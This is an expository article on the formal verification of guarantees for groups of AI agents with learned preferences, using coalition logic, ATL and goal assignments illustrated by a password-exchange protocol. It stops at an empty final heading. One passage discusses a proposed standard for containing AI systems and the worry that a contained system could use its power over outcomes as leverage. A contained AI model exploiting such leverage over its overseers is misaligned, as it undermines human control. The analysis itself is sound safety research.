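# Verifying joint guarantees for groups of AI agents whose preferences are learned

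## Agents, coalitions and guarantees: the basic model

In the study of multi-agent systems, a guarantee is a statement that some of the agents can bring about a particular result whatever the others do. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, computer scientists developed ways to write such statements precisely and check them by machine. They were thinking of processors and communication protocols, whose purposes an engineer could look up in a specification. AI agents built on trained models instead get whatever preferences they have from training, and anyone who wants to know those preferences must infer them from the agents' choices.

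Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work for different companies. Each company has a password-protected dataset and would benefit from seeing the other's, so the agents are assigned to swap passwords. Neither company trusts the other's agent. A's company therefore wants a guarantee that, even if B cheats, B's company will never get into A's company's data unless A's company can get into theirs. B's company wants the same guarantee in case A cheats. The puzzle comes from the logic literature, and the overview *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023) gives a recent version with two people instead of AI agents.

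### The exchange as a game

In the simplest protocol, both agents send a password at the same moment, true or false, and the exchange is over.

| A sends | B sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true password | true password | both have access |
| true password | false password | only B has access |
| false password | true password | only A has access |
| false password | false password | neither has access |

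This table gives most of a concurrent game model. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the general definition, under the name "concurrent game structure". The model has a finite set of agents, a set of states, a list of the basic facts true in each state, and at least one available action for each agent in each state. It also has a transition rule, which takes a state and one action from every agent and returns exactly one next state. The password exchange has two agents and five states: the start and the four results. After the exchange, each agent's only action is "wait", which leaves the state unchanged.

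The model must specify details that an informal description would skip, such as the order in which agents act. If B had to send first, and A could try the password before replying, A's owner would be safe and B's owner would carry all the risk. The model must also account for chance, because many AI agents pick their outputs partly at random, and a rule that returns exactly one next state cannot represent that. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* points out that a modeller can add a fictitious agent, "nature", whose actions determine whatever would have been left to chance. The drawback is that a guarantee for A must then hold whatever nature does, however improbable.

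A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action from what it has seen so far. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describes it as a function from sequences of percepts to actions. In the one-round exchange a strategy amounts to a single choice. Suppose the protocol gains a second round, in which each agent can test the password it received, without yet opening the data, and then either confirm its own password or change it. Now A can follow a proper rule: send the true password, confirm it if B's password works, change it if B's does not. (The extra round protects both owners only if the protocol obliges an agent to confirm once the other's password has proved correct.)

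What a strategy can achieve depends on how much of the past it can use. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2020) lets a strategy depend on the full record of play, including who took which action, and gives a three-agent example to show why. Either of two agents can depart from the plan, both departures lead to the same state, and the third agent has to respond differently to each. If the third agent remembers only the sequence of states, it cannot tell which one departed.

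A strategy profile contains one strategy for every agent, so it fixes the whole course of events, called a play. A coalition is any subset of the agents, including a single agent, all of them or none. Its members need not have agreed to anything. When a coalition's strategies are fixed and everyone else's are left open, the plays that remain possible are the outcomes of the coalition's strategies. The coalition has a guarantee when it has strategies that make the goal true on every outcome.

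If A sends its true password, the outcome is in one of the first two rows of the table, and in the second row A's owner loses its data and gets nothing in return. If A sends a false password, the outcome is in one of the last two rows, and A's owner is safe in both. So A alone can guarantee that its owner's data is protected. A and B together can guarantee a successful exchange by both sending true passwords. Both guarantees hold, but the owners still do not have what they want, because the first guarantee requires A to send a false password and the second requires it to send the true one.

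It is easy to mistakenly specify something weaker than a guarantee. Alur and colleagues discuss Gigamax, a protocol for sharing memory among processors, which engineers had checked for deadlock. The specification required that it always be possible for a given processor to eventually read and write, which is true if all the processors could cooperate to give it access. The stronger requirement is that the processor can get access whatever the others do, but the older logic used for the specification could not express this.

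### Goals that extend over time

Owners care about more than the next step, so the logics have four temporal operators for expressing goals. "Next" requires a condition to hold in the state after the present one. "Always" requires it now and in every later state of the play, while "eventually" requires it in at least one state, now or later. "Until" joins two conditions: the second must become true at some point, and the first must hold in every state before that. The everyday word "until" does not require the second condition to become true, so someone can promise to wait until the bus comes without promising that it will come.

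A's owner has an "always" goal, that whenever B has access to A's data, A has access to B's. The shared aim is an "eventually" goal, that both have access at some point. It has no deadline, so an exchange that takes ten years satisfies it. Enqvist and Goranko also write a stricter version of the shared aim using "until", in which neither side has access without the other until both have it.

### Some system, or this one

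A list of guarantees is satisfiable if at least one model makes the whole list true. Model checking determines whether the list is true in one given model. Jamroga presents both alongside validity, which means that a property holds in all possible systems.

Suppose the list requires A and B to follow a single plan that makes the exchange succeed if both keep to it and protects each owner if the other's agent departs from it. In the one-round protocol the list is false, because the exchange needs both agents to send true passwords, and an agent that does so leaves its owner exposed if the other agent departs from the plan. The list is still satisfiable, because it is true in a protocol where a trusted intermediary releases the two passwords together if both are genuine and otherwise releases neither. The two middle rows of the table then end in "neither has access", so sending the true password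 is safe.

A designer can therefore use a satisfiability result to learn whether a suitable protocol could exist, but the result should not reassure an owner whose agent is already running a particular protocol. If the list is unsatisfiable, though, no protocol can satisfy it, so the owner can stop looking for a better one.

Researchers have used model checkers on real problems similar to the password case. In *A Game-Based Verification of Non-Repudiation and Fair Exchange Protocols*, Kremer and Raskin (2003) used games to model protocols that stop a party from later denying its part in an exchange. They wrote the requirements in Alur and colleagues' alternating-time logic and checked them automatically with a program called Mocha. For the basic form of that logic, the time a check takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. The difficulty is usually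 the size of the model. Alur and colleagues warn that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of the system's description, so thirty yes-or-no variables can produce more than a billion states.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

The model so far does not include what A or B wants. A "goal" in these logics is a property of plays, and A might not choose to bring about a goal that it can guarantee. If B's owner wants to rely on A behaving well because A does not want to cheat, the model must include A's preferences.

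A learned preference is a ranking of outcomes, or a numerical reward attached to them, that training has produced and an observer infers from the agent's choices. Any document in which developers state what the agent should prefer is evidence only of their intentions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined patterns of choice across many scenarios and found that language models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable, including values that nobody had programmed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that delegating decisions to a model also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices. In the password case, A's owner may be relying on preferences it has never examined.

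A ranking that predicts which outcomes a model chooses may not predict how well the model works to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven language models pairs of outcomes to choose between, such as lives saved in one country or in another. They fitted a number to each outcome so that a larger gap between two numbers meant a more predictable choice. The numbers predicted about 94% of the choices that were not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Ignoring ties, blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

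*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) adds that an agent's actions reflect both its preferences and its errors. A move that looks selfish may come from planning only one step ahead. Sometimes no single preference ranking fits. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models' numerical judgments of what a person wants, such as how much the person would pay for an item. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, it found large inconsistencies that no one utility function could reproduce. Those judgments were about someone else's preferences, but an agent that consults a model to find out what its owner wants has the same problem.

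Even when an agent has a preference ranking and acts on it without error, its choices rarely rule out every other ranking. The feasible preference set is the set of all agent preferences consistent with the observed data. Judging consistency requires an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. A common one is that the agents play an equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) defines the set this way for two players in a one-round game, as every pair of payoff tables under which neither player could gain more than a small margin by switching strategy alone. A margin of zero means exact equilibrium, and a wider margin admits more preferences.

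Suppose the two agents have swapped passwords a thousand times and both have always sent true ones. Under the equilibrium assumption with a zero margin, this says one thing about A. Its only alternative was to send a false password while B sent a true one, so, writing *u* for the value A places on a result,

*u*(both have access) ≥ *u*(only A has access).

The data place no limit on how A values the other two results. Here are three preferences that all pass the test:

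| What A might prefer | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | A's best reply to a false password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fair swap, and otherwise its own side's advantage | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | send a false one |
| B having the data, whatever A gets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | send the true one |
| nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

No number of further honest exchanges would rule out any of the three rows. As Barbara and colleagues note, a payoff table of zeros, like the one in the last row, is compatible with any equilibrium. Perfect indifference can therefore never be ruled out on this evidence, and an indifferent agent has no reason to be honest in future. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) extends the definition to several agents acting over many steps. It finds the same ambiguity in a small coordination game, where observing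 one equilibrium fixes a single comparison per player and leaves every other reward unconstrained.

When several preferences fit the data equally well, many researchers add a rule that picks one. Someone checking a guarantee has reason to keep the whole set, because a guarantee that holds for the chosen preference may fail for another.

### Who cannot see what

"Partial observation" covers two problems in this field. In the first, the verifier (whoever checks the guarantee) cannot see the agents' preferences. This is the problem in the last table, and it remains even if A and B can see everything that happens in the exchange. In the second, the agents cannot see the whole state, which can happen even when the verifier knows exactly what each agent wants.

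In a variant of the two-round protocol, A cannot test the password it received. A has sent its true password and must now confirm or change it, aiming to complete an honest exchange and block a dishonest one. Confirming works if B was honest, and changing works if B cheated. A knows that one of these actions will work, but it cannot tell the two cases apart, and neither action works in both. Jamroga illustrates this distinction with robots sent into a burning building. They may be able to rescue everyone without knowing that they can, or know that they can without knowing how. A guarantee that A could use has to rest on a strategy that gives the same action whenever A sees the same thing.

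More data about past choices may shrink the set of preferences a verifier has to consider, but it would not help an agent that cannot test a password. Giving the agent a better sensor would not necessarily help the verifier learn the agent's preferences.

### Guaranteed against what?

A's owner asked for a promise that holds "even if B cheats". What the promise has to withstand can mean four things.

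- All behaviour: the promise holds whatever B does, including moves that would hurt B's own side.
- Rational behaviour: the promise holds as long as B pursues its own preferences, which the verifier takes as known.
- Every preference the data allow: the promise holds for each member of B's feasible preference set, provided that B pursues whichever one it has.
- A probability distribution: the promise holds with at least a stated probability, say 99%, when B's preferences or behaviour follow a distribution estimated from data.

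## When separate guarantees contradict one another

Checking a guarantee that holds against all behaviour doesn't require knowing what any agent wants, so these guarantees are the simplest case for asking whether several can hold at once. Suppose A's owner wants a protocol in which A alone can keep B out of A's data, and B's owner wants one in which B alone can ensure that it gets in. Each request makes sense by itself, but no protocol can meet both, because if A and B each carried out their strategies, B would both get in and be kept out.

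Contradictions are harder to spot when the list of guarantees is longer and the coalitions overlap. The general test for them came from asking which combinations of powers a group of agents can have.

### What each coalition can force

An effectivity function, written *E*, lists for each coalition the sets of outcomes it can force. A set *X* belongs to *E*(*C*) when coalition *C* has a combination of actions that keeps the outcome inside *X* whatever everyone else does. Moulin and Peleg used these functions in 1982 in social choice theory, which studies how rules turn many people's choices into one decision. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) brought the idea into modal logic, which has operators for notions such as "must" and "can".

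For the one-round password exchange, the smallest sets that each coalition can force are these:

| Coalition | Sets of outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | {both, only B} by sending the true password; {only A, neither} by sending a false one |
| B | {both, only A} by sending the true password; {only B, neither} by sending a false one |
| A and B | {both}; {only A}; {only B}; {neither} |
| nobody | {both, only A, only B, neither} |

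The full function also contains every larger set. The empty coalition has no actions, so it "forces" only what is bound to happen.

Five conditions hold in every game of this kind. Here *N* is the set of all agents, *S* is the set of all outcomes and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ∅ ∉ *E*(*C*) | No coalition can force the impossible. |
| Safety | *S* ∈ *E*(*C*) | Every coalition can force "some outcome or other". |
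| Outcome monotonicity | if *X* ∈ *E*(*C*) and *X* ⊆ *Y*, then *Y* ∈ *E*(*C*) | A coalition that can force a goal can force any weaker goal. |
| *N*-maximality | if *S*∖*X* ∉ *E*(∅), then *X* ∈ *E*(*N*) | If an outcome in *X* is possible, all the agents together can bring one about. |
| Superadditivity | *X* ∩ *Y* ∈ *E*(*C* ∪ *D*) whenever *C* and *D* are disjoint, *X* ∈ *E*(*C*) and *Y* ∈ *E*(*D*) | If disjoint coalitions can force *X* and *Y*, their union can force both. |

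Superadditivity is the main condition used to find contradictions. Under this condition, if two coalitions with no members in common can each force the outcome into some set, together they can force it into the overlap of the two sets, because each can carry out its own plan without disturbing the other's. For example, if A can force {only A, neither} and B can force {only B, neither}, together they can force "neither". Coalitions may be able to force more together than the condition requires. If a safe opens only when two agents both turn their keys, each agent alone can only force it to stay shut, but together they can open it.

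### From powers to games

Coalition Logic, which Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, presented in full, is a language for these powers. The formula [*C*]φ is true in a state when coalition *C* has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state whatever the others do. Formulas can nest, so [*C*][*D*]φ means that *C* can force a state in which *D* can force φ. Each condition on effectivity functions has a matching axiom, and Ågotnes and Alechina (2018), in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*, give the two lists in full. Superadditivity becomes

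([*C*]φ ∧ [*D*]ψ) → [*C* ∪ *D*](φ ∧ ψ), for disjoint *C* and *D*.

Pauly called an effectivity function "playable" if it meets the five conditions. According to Pauly's representation theorem, the playable functions are exactly the ones that come from games. This would let a designer write down the powers each coalition should have, check the five conditions and know that a suitable one-step protocol exists.

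Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, showed that the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, the outcomes are the natural numbers, and the only agent can force the outcome into any infinite set. The empty coalition can force it into any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold. But the empty coalition can force the outcome to be a number other than 7, so 7 can never come up, and the same is true of every other number. Some number has to come up, so no game has these powers.

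Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding a sixth condition, which requires the empty coalition to have a smallest set that it can force. In a game, this is the set of outcomes that can occur. They called functions that meet all six conditions "truly playable" and proved that these correspond exactly to games. When the number of outcomes is finite, the sixth condition follows from the other five, so Pauly's original theorem holds. The correction leaves the valid formulas of Coalition Logic unchanged, so it does not affect the test for contradictions.

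Even a correct effectivity function can miss a change in an agent's influence. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or leave the decision to the junior robot. Suppose delegation breaks, so that delegating always closes the gate. The junior robot has lost all its influence, but every coalition can force exactly the same sets of outcomes as before, so an engineer who specified only those sets would miss the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore also record the exact range of outcomes that each action leaves open. This record reveals the fault, because the senior robot no longer has an action that leaves both "open" and "closed" possible.

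### A test for contradictions

*Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (Li and Ju, 2024) proves a result that gives an exact test for whether a list of one-step guarantees is contradictory. The list may contain guarantees, written [*C*]φ (*C* can force φ), and denials, written ¬[*D*]ψ (*D* cannot force ψ).

1. Add one denial that is always true: all the agents together cannot force a contradiction.
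2. Find every denial about all the agents together. If they cannot force ψ, then ψ is false in every possible next state, so add "not ψ" to a stock of facts about the next state.
3. For each denial ¬[*D*]ψ, select guarantees whose coalitions lie inside *D* and have no members in common. Try every such selection, including the empty one.
4. Check whether the selected goals, together with the stock of facts, entail ψ. If they do, the list is contradictory. By superadditivity the selected coalitions can force all their goals together, and *D* contains all of them, so *D* can force ψ after all.
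5. If no selection produces a contradiction for any denial, some model makes the whole list true.

Suppose agent 1 can force *p* and agent 2 can force not-*p*. The coalitions {1} and {2} are disjoint and their goals contradict each other, which the denial from step 1 rules out. No model makes both claims true, however many other agents it has. The owners' requests at the start of this section have the same form.

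If {1,2} can force *p* and {1,3} can force not-*p*, both coalitions contain agent 1, so step 3 never combines them. Each goal is also possible by itself, so the list is consistent. In the simplest model, agent 1 decides alone. In another model, agent 1 needs help. Agent 1 proposes *p* or not-*p*, agent 2 can confirm or block a proposal of *p*, and agent 3 can do the same for not-*p*. A blocked proposal produces the opposite result. Agents 1 and 2 can then force *p*, and agents 1 and 3 can force not-*p*, but agent 1 alone can force neither.

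In both models, agent 1 has to choose between *p* and not-*p*. Two owners could each receive a true guarantee, one for *p* and one for not-*p*, and one of them would still not get the guaranteed outcome. To rule this out, the owners need a joint witness, a single strategy profile under which every coalition secures its goal. The formula [*C*]φ does not express that such a profile exists.

Denials can conflict with guarantees in less obvious ways. Suppose the designer of a one-step exchange wants agents A and B each to be able to keep the other out, but also wants to prevent them from jointly abandoning the exchange, that is, ending with "neither has access". These requirements are contradictory, because if each agent can keep the other out, both can do so at once, and then neither has access.

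Li and Ju show that a list which passes the test has a model by building one. Each agent names one item on the list, and a guarantee takes effect when every member of its coalition names it, so two guarantees whose coalitions share a member never take effect together. The denials are numbered. The model adds up the numbers that agents name, wrapping round like the hours on a clock, and the total picks out a denial whose ψ is to be false. Whatever the members of *D* do, an agent outside *D* can choose a number that brings the total to *D*'s denial. The other outsiders can stay out of every guarantee, so that only guarantees inside *D* take effect. Because the list passed the test, the goals of those guarantees are compatible with ψ being false.

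If the goals themselves contain guarantees, step 4 requires running the same test on shorter formulas. Pauly showed that deciding satisfiability in Coalition Logic is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the list, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Pauly traced the difficulty to the agents' ability to combine strategies when they form a coalition. Without that ability, the problem would be NP-complete, so a computer could at least check a proposed solution quickly.

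### Guarantees over time

Coalition Logic looks one step ahead. Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), the logic that Alur and colleagues defined, attaches a coalition to each of the four temporal operators. The formula ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩ always φ means that *C* has strategies that keep φ true in every state of every outcome. The formulas with "next", "eventually" and "until" work in the same way, and ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩ next φ means the same as [*C*]φ. Write *a* for "A has access to B's data" and *b* for "B has access to A's data". The two main requirements for the password exchange are then

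⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always (*b* → *a*) and ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ eventually (*a* ∧ *b*).

In ATL, each temporal operator must directly follow a coalition. A more expressive version, ATL*, removes this restriction, so a formula can give one coalition a combined goal such as "always *p*, and eventually *q*".

Superadditivity still holds for disjoint coalitions, but the one-step test can now miss contradictions. Suppose agent 1 can keep *p* true forever and agent 2 can eventually make *p* false. These guarantees contradict each other, but the test would find no problem at any step, because agent 2 could always postpone its move. A procedure for ATL must also check that each "eventually" condition is met at some point.

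| Logic | What it can express | Deciding whether a list is satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | what coalitions can force in the next step | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | goals over time, one temporal operator per coalition | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | combined goals over time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-Order Coalition Logic | one-step goals, with any order of choices and named actions | undecidable |

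EXPTIME-complete means that the worst cases take time exponential in the length of the list. For 2EXPTIME, the exponent is itself exponential. The complexity results for ATL and ATL* assume that agents see the whole state.

Typical lists of guarantees may be much easier to check than the worst ones. *MsATL* (Niewiadomski, Kacprzak and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that searches for a model of an ATL formula. On a randomly generated formula with 33 nested strategy operators, the program took 0.43 seconds, while the only other available tool took more than an hour. The user sets the number of agents and the number of local states per agent, so a failed search does not by itself rule out a larger model.

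The program can also search for systems in which agents see only part of the state. In 2020 nobody knew whether any method could always decide satisfiability for such systems. Niewiadomski and colleagues tested a list requiring that an agent can reach a certain kind of state and has a way to win from every state of that kind, but has no single strategy for winning from the start. Like the robots in the burning building, an agent with a partial view may know that it can win without knowing how. The program found the list satisfiable for such agents, in about 80 seconds, and unsatisfiable for agents that see everything.

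In [*C*]φ, the coalition chooses first and everyone else responds. *First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) presents a logic that allows other orders. For example, it can express that an attacker has a response to each of a defender's actions that wins whatever the environment does. It can also require two agents to perform the same action. Catta and colleagues suggest using the logic for contracts that let agents swap assets or passwords without trusting one another. An engineer could use it to check whether a swap still works when an intruder copies an honest agent's actions.

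Satisfiability then becomes undecidable, so no program can correctly tell for every list whether it is contradictory. Catta and colleagues found a complete set of axioms and rules. A program that works through all possible proofs will therefore eventually detect any contradictory list, but it may run forever on a consistent one. Checking an existing finite protocol is still possible, and is PSPACE-complete.

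### When one agent's action blocks another's

Superadditivity depends on independence of agents, the assumption that any two disjoint coalitions can perform their available actions at the same time. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) argue that this assumption is too strong. In one of their examples, two agents are in a room with one chair, so either can sit but not both. In another, from the logician Marek Sergot, two agents want to pass through a doorway wide enough for only one. Software agents are in the same position when only one at a time can lock a file.

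Li and Ju count an action as available if it is compatible with at least one way the others might act. For example, agent 1 can force "agent 1 is in the chair" by sitting down, and agent 2 can force the opposite by taking the chair. These two guarantees contradict each other in every ordinary concurrent game model, but they are consistent under Li and Ju's definition. An owner who relied on agent 1's guarantee would therefore get the chair only if agent 2 did not take it. In the test, dropping independence means that a selection in step 3 can include guarantees from at most one non-empty coalition, so guarantees held by different agents never combine.

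A modeller can keep independence by treating the actions as attempts, since both agents can always try to sit. Li and Ju object that this makes every action available, even though it is sensible to say that two agents cannot sit at the same time. They add that the result of two simultaneous attempts may not be determined. But attempts are useful for checking guarantees because the model must then specify what happens when both agents try. If agent 2 wins ties, agent 1 has no guarantee of the chair, and if the result is random, neither agent has one. Knowing this is more useful to an owner than having a guarantee that no longer holds when another agent acts.

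The minimal logic also drops the assumptions that every coalition always has an available action and that each combination of actions has exactly one result. Without the second assumption, even all the agents together may be unable to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular player wins at dice. Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight logics, and Li and Ju gave complete axioms for all of them. Chen and colleagues report that later work has extended the eight logics to the language of ATL.

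### Specifying what agents must not be able to do

Many safety requirements concern what agents cannot do. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) gives inability its own operator and works out the operator's laws. A coalition *C* is unable to force φ when, for each of its joint actions, the other agents have some response that makes φ false. The operator is only shorthand for ¬[*C*]φ, so the test for contradictions already covers it. But several of the laws affect how designers should write requirements.

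If five agents together cannot force a data breach, no smaller group of them can. But guaranteeing that no single agent can force a breach does not rule out that the five can do so together, as in the case of the safe with two keys. The designer should therefore state the guarantee for the largest group that might collude. A guarantee against a weaker goal also covers stronger ones. Agents that cannot force a leak of at least one record cannot force a leak of all of them, so the designer should rule out the weakest goal that would still do harm.

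An attacker's inability to force a breach does not mean that the defender can prevent one. Wang shows this with the game of matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails at the same moment. Neither can force a match and neither can force a mismatch. If a match counts as a breach, the attacker cannot be sure of causing one and the defender cannot be sure of avoiding one. A designer therefore has at least three requirements to choose from, and each of them implies the ones above it:

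- ¬[*C*] breach: coalition *C* cannot be certain of causing a breach.
- [everyone outside *C*] ¬breach: the other agents can prevent one.
- [∅] ¬breach: no combination of actions causes one.

In the one-round password exchange, the outcome "only B has access" counts as a breach. B cannot force this outcome, because A might send a false password, and A can prevent it by sending one. The two weaker requirements therefore hold, but the strongest one fails, and A's owner is exposed whenever A is honest.

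A second paper, *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), defines "full inability" as the position of a coalition that can force neither a proposition nor its negation. A minor voter who can neither pass nor veto a bill is in this position. Wang proposes full inability as a standard for containing AI systems. A system that cannot force a breach may still be able to guarantee that none occurs, and Wang is concerned that it could use this power as leverage.

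That standard suits a decision like the vote, where either result is acceptable. Applied to a breach, it conflicts with the strongest of the three requirements. If no combination of actions causes a breach, then every coalition, including the contained system, can trivially guarantee that there is none, but full inability requires that the contained system cannot guarantee this. The test finds the contradiction from the single guarantee [∅] ¬breach, because the empty coalition is a subset of every other coalition. Leverage is not a concern here, because a system cannot bargain with its power to prevent something that cannot happen.

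## One set of strategies that protects every coalition

A guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do does not depend on their preferences, so a mistake in inferring those preferences cannot break it. If A can keep its owner's data safe whatever B does, the data stay safe even if B's developers retrain it, an attacker takes control of it, or it accidentally acts against its own preferences.

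A guarantee that passes the check holds even if B has read A's strategy in full, because the check fixes that strategy and then considers everything B could do. If there are several outsiders, the check covers every way they could collude. The guarantee therefore also holds against rational behaviour, every preference the data allow and any probability distribution over B's behaviour. A's owner still has to assume that A follows its strategy and that the model includes every action open to B.

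The drawback is that outsiders can spoil many useful goals. A alone cannot guarantee an exchange, because B can refuse to take part. Enqvist and Goranko call treating all outsiders as adversaries a "somewhat extreme perspective", since agents usually cooperate on some things and compete on others. Their logic still requires a plan to protect against all behaviour by outsiders, but the plan must also achieve a shared goal when everyone follows it.

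### One profile, several goals

Enqvist and Goranko introduced the idea in 2018 with Group Protecting Coalition Logic, in which every goal concerns the next state. *The Temporal Logic of Coalitional Goal Assignments in Concurrent Multiplayer Games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2022) extended it to goals over time. The extended logic is called TLCGA.

A goal assignment, written γ, gives each coalition *C* a goal γ(*C*), which uses one of the temporal operators. A coalition with no goal of its own gets a trivial one that every play satisfies. The formula ⟨[γ]⟩ has this truth condition:

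⟨[γ]⟩ is true at a state *s* if and only if there is a strategy profile Σ such that, for every coalition *C*, every path in paths(*s*, Σ, *C*) satisfies γ(*C*).

Here paths(*s*, Σ, *C*) is the set of all sequences of states that can follow from *s* when the members of *C* keep to their parts of Σ and the other agents do anything. A profile that meets the condition is a joint witness. A verifier tests a profile one coalition at a time, fixing the members' strategies and letting the other agents act in any way. An agent that belongs to three coalitions uses the same strategy in all three tests.

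A list of separate ATL guarantees puts the same words in a different order:

- Separate guarantees: for every coalition there are strategies that secure its goal.
- Joint witness: there is one profile in which every coalition's strategies secure its goal.

In the first case, agent 1 may need different strategies as a member of {1,2} and as a member of {1,3}, while in the second it has a single strategy for both. If only one coalition has a non-trivial goal, the two conditions are equivalent, so ATL is a fragment of TLCGA.

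The order also makes no difference when the coalitions have no members in common. Each coalition can follow its own strategy without disturbing the others, so all their strategies fit into a single profile. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* lists this principle as an axiom called Merge, which generalises superadditivity. One ATL check per coalition is therefore enough when the coalitions are disjoint.

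Overlapping coalitions need a joint witness, and a quick test can show that there is none. If every agent follows Σ, only one play results, and it is an outcome for every coalition. That play must therefore satisfy every coalition's goal. The earlier case in which {1,2} can force *p* and {1,3} can force not-*p* fails this test.

A verifier cannot always avoid overlaps by splitting a coalition's goal into goals for its individual members. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) shows that a coalition may be able to achieve a goal that does not split into parts its members can achieve alone. The safe with two keys is a simple case. The paper therefore also allows a split into smaller groups. The verifier checks each group's goals under an assumption about how the rest of the system behaves, then checks that the assumption is correct.

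### The password exchange in full

As before, *a* means that A has access to B's data and *b* that B has access to A's data. Reading ▷ as "has the goal", the owners' whole request is

⟨[ {A, B} ▷ eventually (*a* ∧ *b*); {A} ▷ always (*b* → *a*); {B} ▷ always (*a* → *b*) ]⟩.

The shared goal no longer needs to be the stricter version, in which neither side has access alone until both have it. When both agents follow a joint witness, both individual goals hold, so neither side ever has access without the other.

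{A} and {B} are disjoint, so their two goals cause no difficulty. The shared goal does, because {A, B} overlaps with both. Whether a joint witness exists depends on the available actions. Enqvist and Goranko do not specify these, and the two sets of actions below are illustrations not taken from their work.

In the first set, each agent can "send" its genuine password or "keep" it in every round, and nobody can take back a sent password. The model has four states, one for each combination of passwords sent. As in the one-round protocol, each of the three guarantees holds on its own, because either agent can protect its owner by keeping its password, and together they can complete the exchange by sending both.

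Suppose a single profile achieved all three goals. When both agents follow it, they exchange passwords, so there is a first round in which at least one of them sends. Suppose A sends in that round. If the profile has B keep its password, B has access and A does not, so A's goal fails. If the profile has B send too, B can deviate and keep its password, and A's goal fails again. The same argument applies with the names swapped if B sends first. So no joint witness exists, and adding more rounds would not help. Having B send its password a round late would not help either, because A's goal contains "always" and one round of exposure breaks it.

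The second set adds the action "deposit", which hands a password to a trusted intermediary like the one described earlier. The intermediary releases both passwords as soon as it has them. Each password can now be with its own agent, on deposit or with the other agent. This gives eight states rather than nine, because two deposits immediately become a completed exchange.

Consider the profile in which each agent deposits its password in the first round and then does nothing. If both follow it, both have access after one round. If A follows it and B does not, these are the possibilities:

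| What B does | Does A get access? | Does B get access? | Is A's goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its password forever | no | no | yes |
| deposits it later | yes, at the same time as B | yes, at the same time as A | yes |
| sends it directly to A | yes | no | yes |

The case in which only B follows the plan is symmetric. All three goals hold, so the profile is a joint witness and the formula is true. A's owner is safe without knowing anything about B's preferences. But A has no guarantee that the exchange will succeed, and B can leave A's password on deposit forever.

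The owners now have to trust the intermediary. The model's transition rule assumes that the intermediary checks the passwords and never releases one without the other. If it were a third agent that could choose to release only A's password, A's guarantee would fail. Goranko (2024) notes in the lecture slides *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments* that such deals are now arranged with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The owners then have to trust the program's code.

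*Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* uses the two-round protocol described earlier to obtain a joint witness. The protocol requires an agent to confirm after a successful test. Without this rule, the argument about the first agent to send would also apply to the first agent to confirm.

### How to search for a joint witness

A verifier cannot try every profile, because strategies can depend on the whole history and there are infinitely many of them. Enqvist and Goranko prove that a goal assignment over time is equivalent to a condition on the present state together with a condition on the next one. For the password formula, suppose the exchange is not yet complete. Neither individual goal may be broken already, and there must be a joint action with three properties:

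1. If both agents perform their parts, the whole formula is true in the next state.
2. If only A does, A can still secure its own goal from the next state.
3. If only B does, B can still secure its own goal from the next state.

The verifier can use this to compute the set of states where the formula is true. It starts with the state in which both agents have access, where the formula is clearly true. It then adds every state that has a suitable joint action, replacing "the whole formula is true" in the first property with "the next state is already in the set". It repeats this step until the set stops growing.

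With only "send" and "keep", the set never grows. The only joint action that leads from the starting state to the completed exchange is for both agents to send, and it lacks the second property because B might keep its password. The two states in which only one agent has access already break an individual goal. When "deposit" is also available, the starting state joins the set in the first round of the calculation, because depositing both passwords has all three properties.

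Building the set outward from the completed exchange also rules out endless postponement. If both agents keep their passwords in every round, no step does any harm, but the exchange never happens. When every goal is an "always" goal, there is nothing to postpone, and the verifier instead starts with all the states and removes those that fail.

### When the order of moves matters

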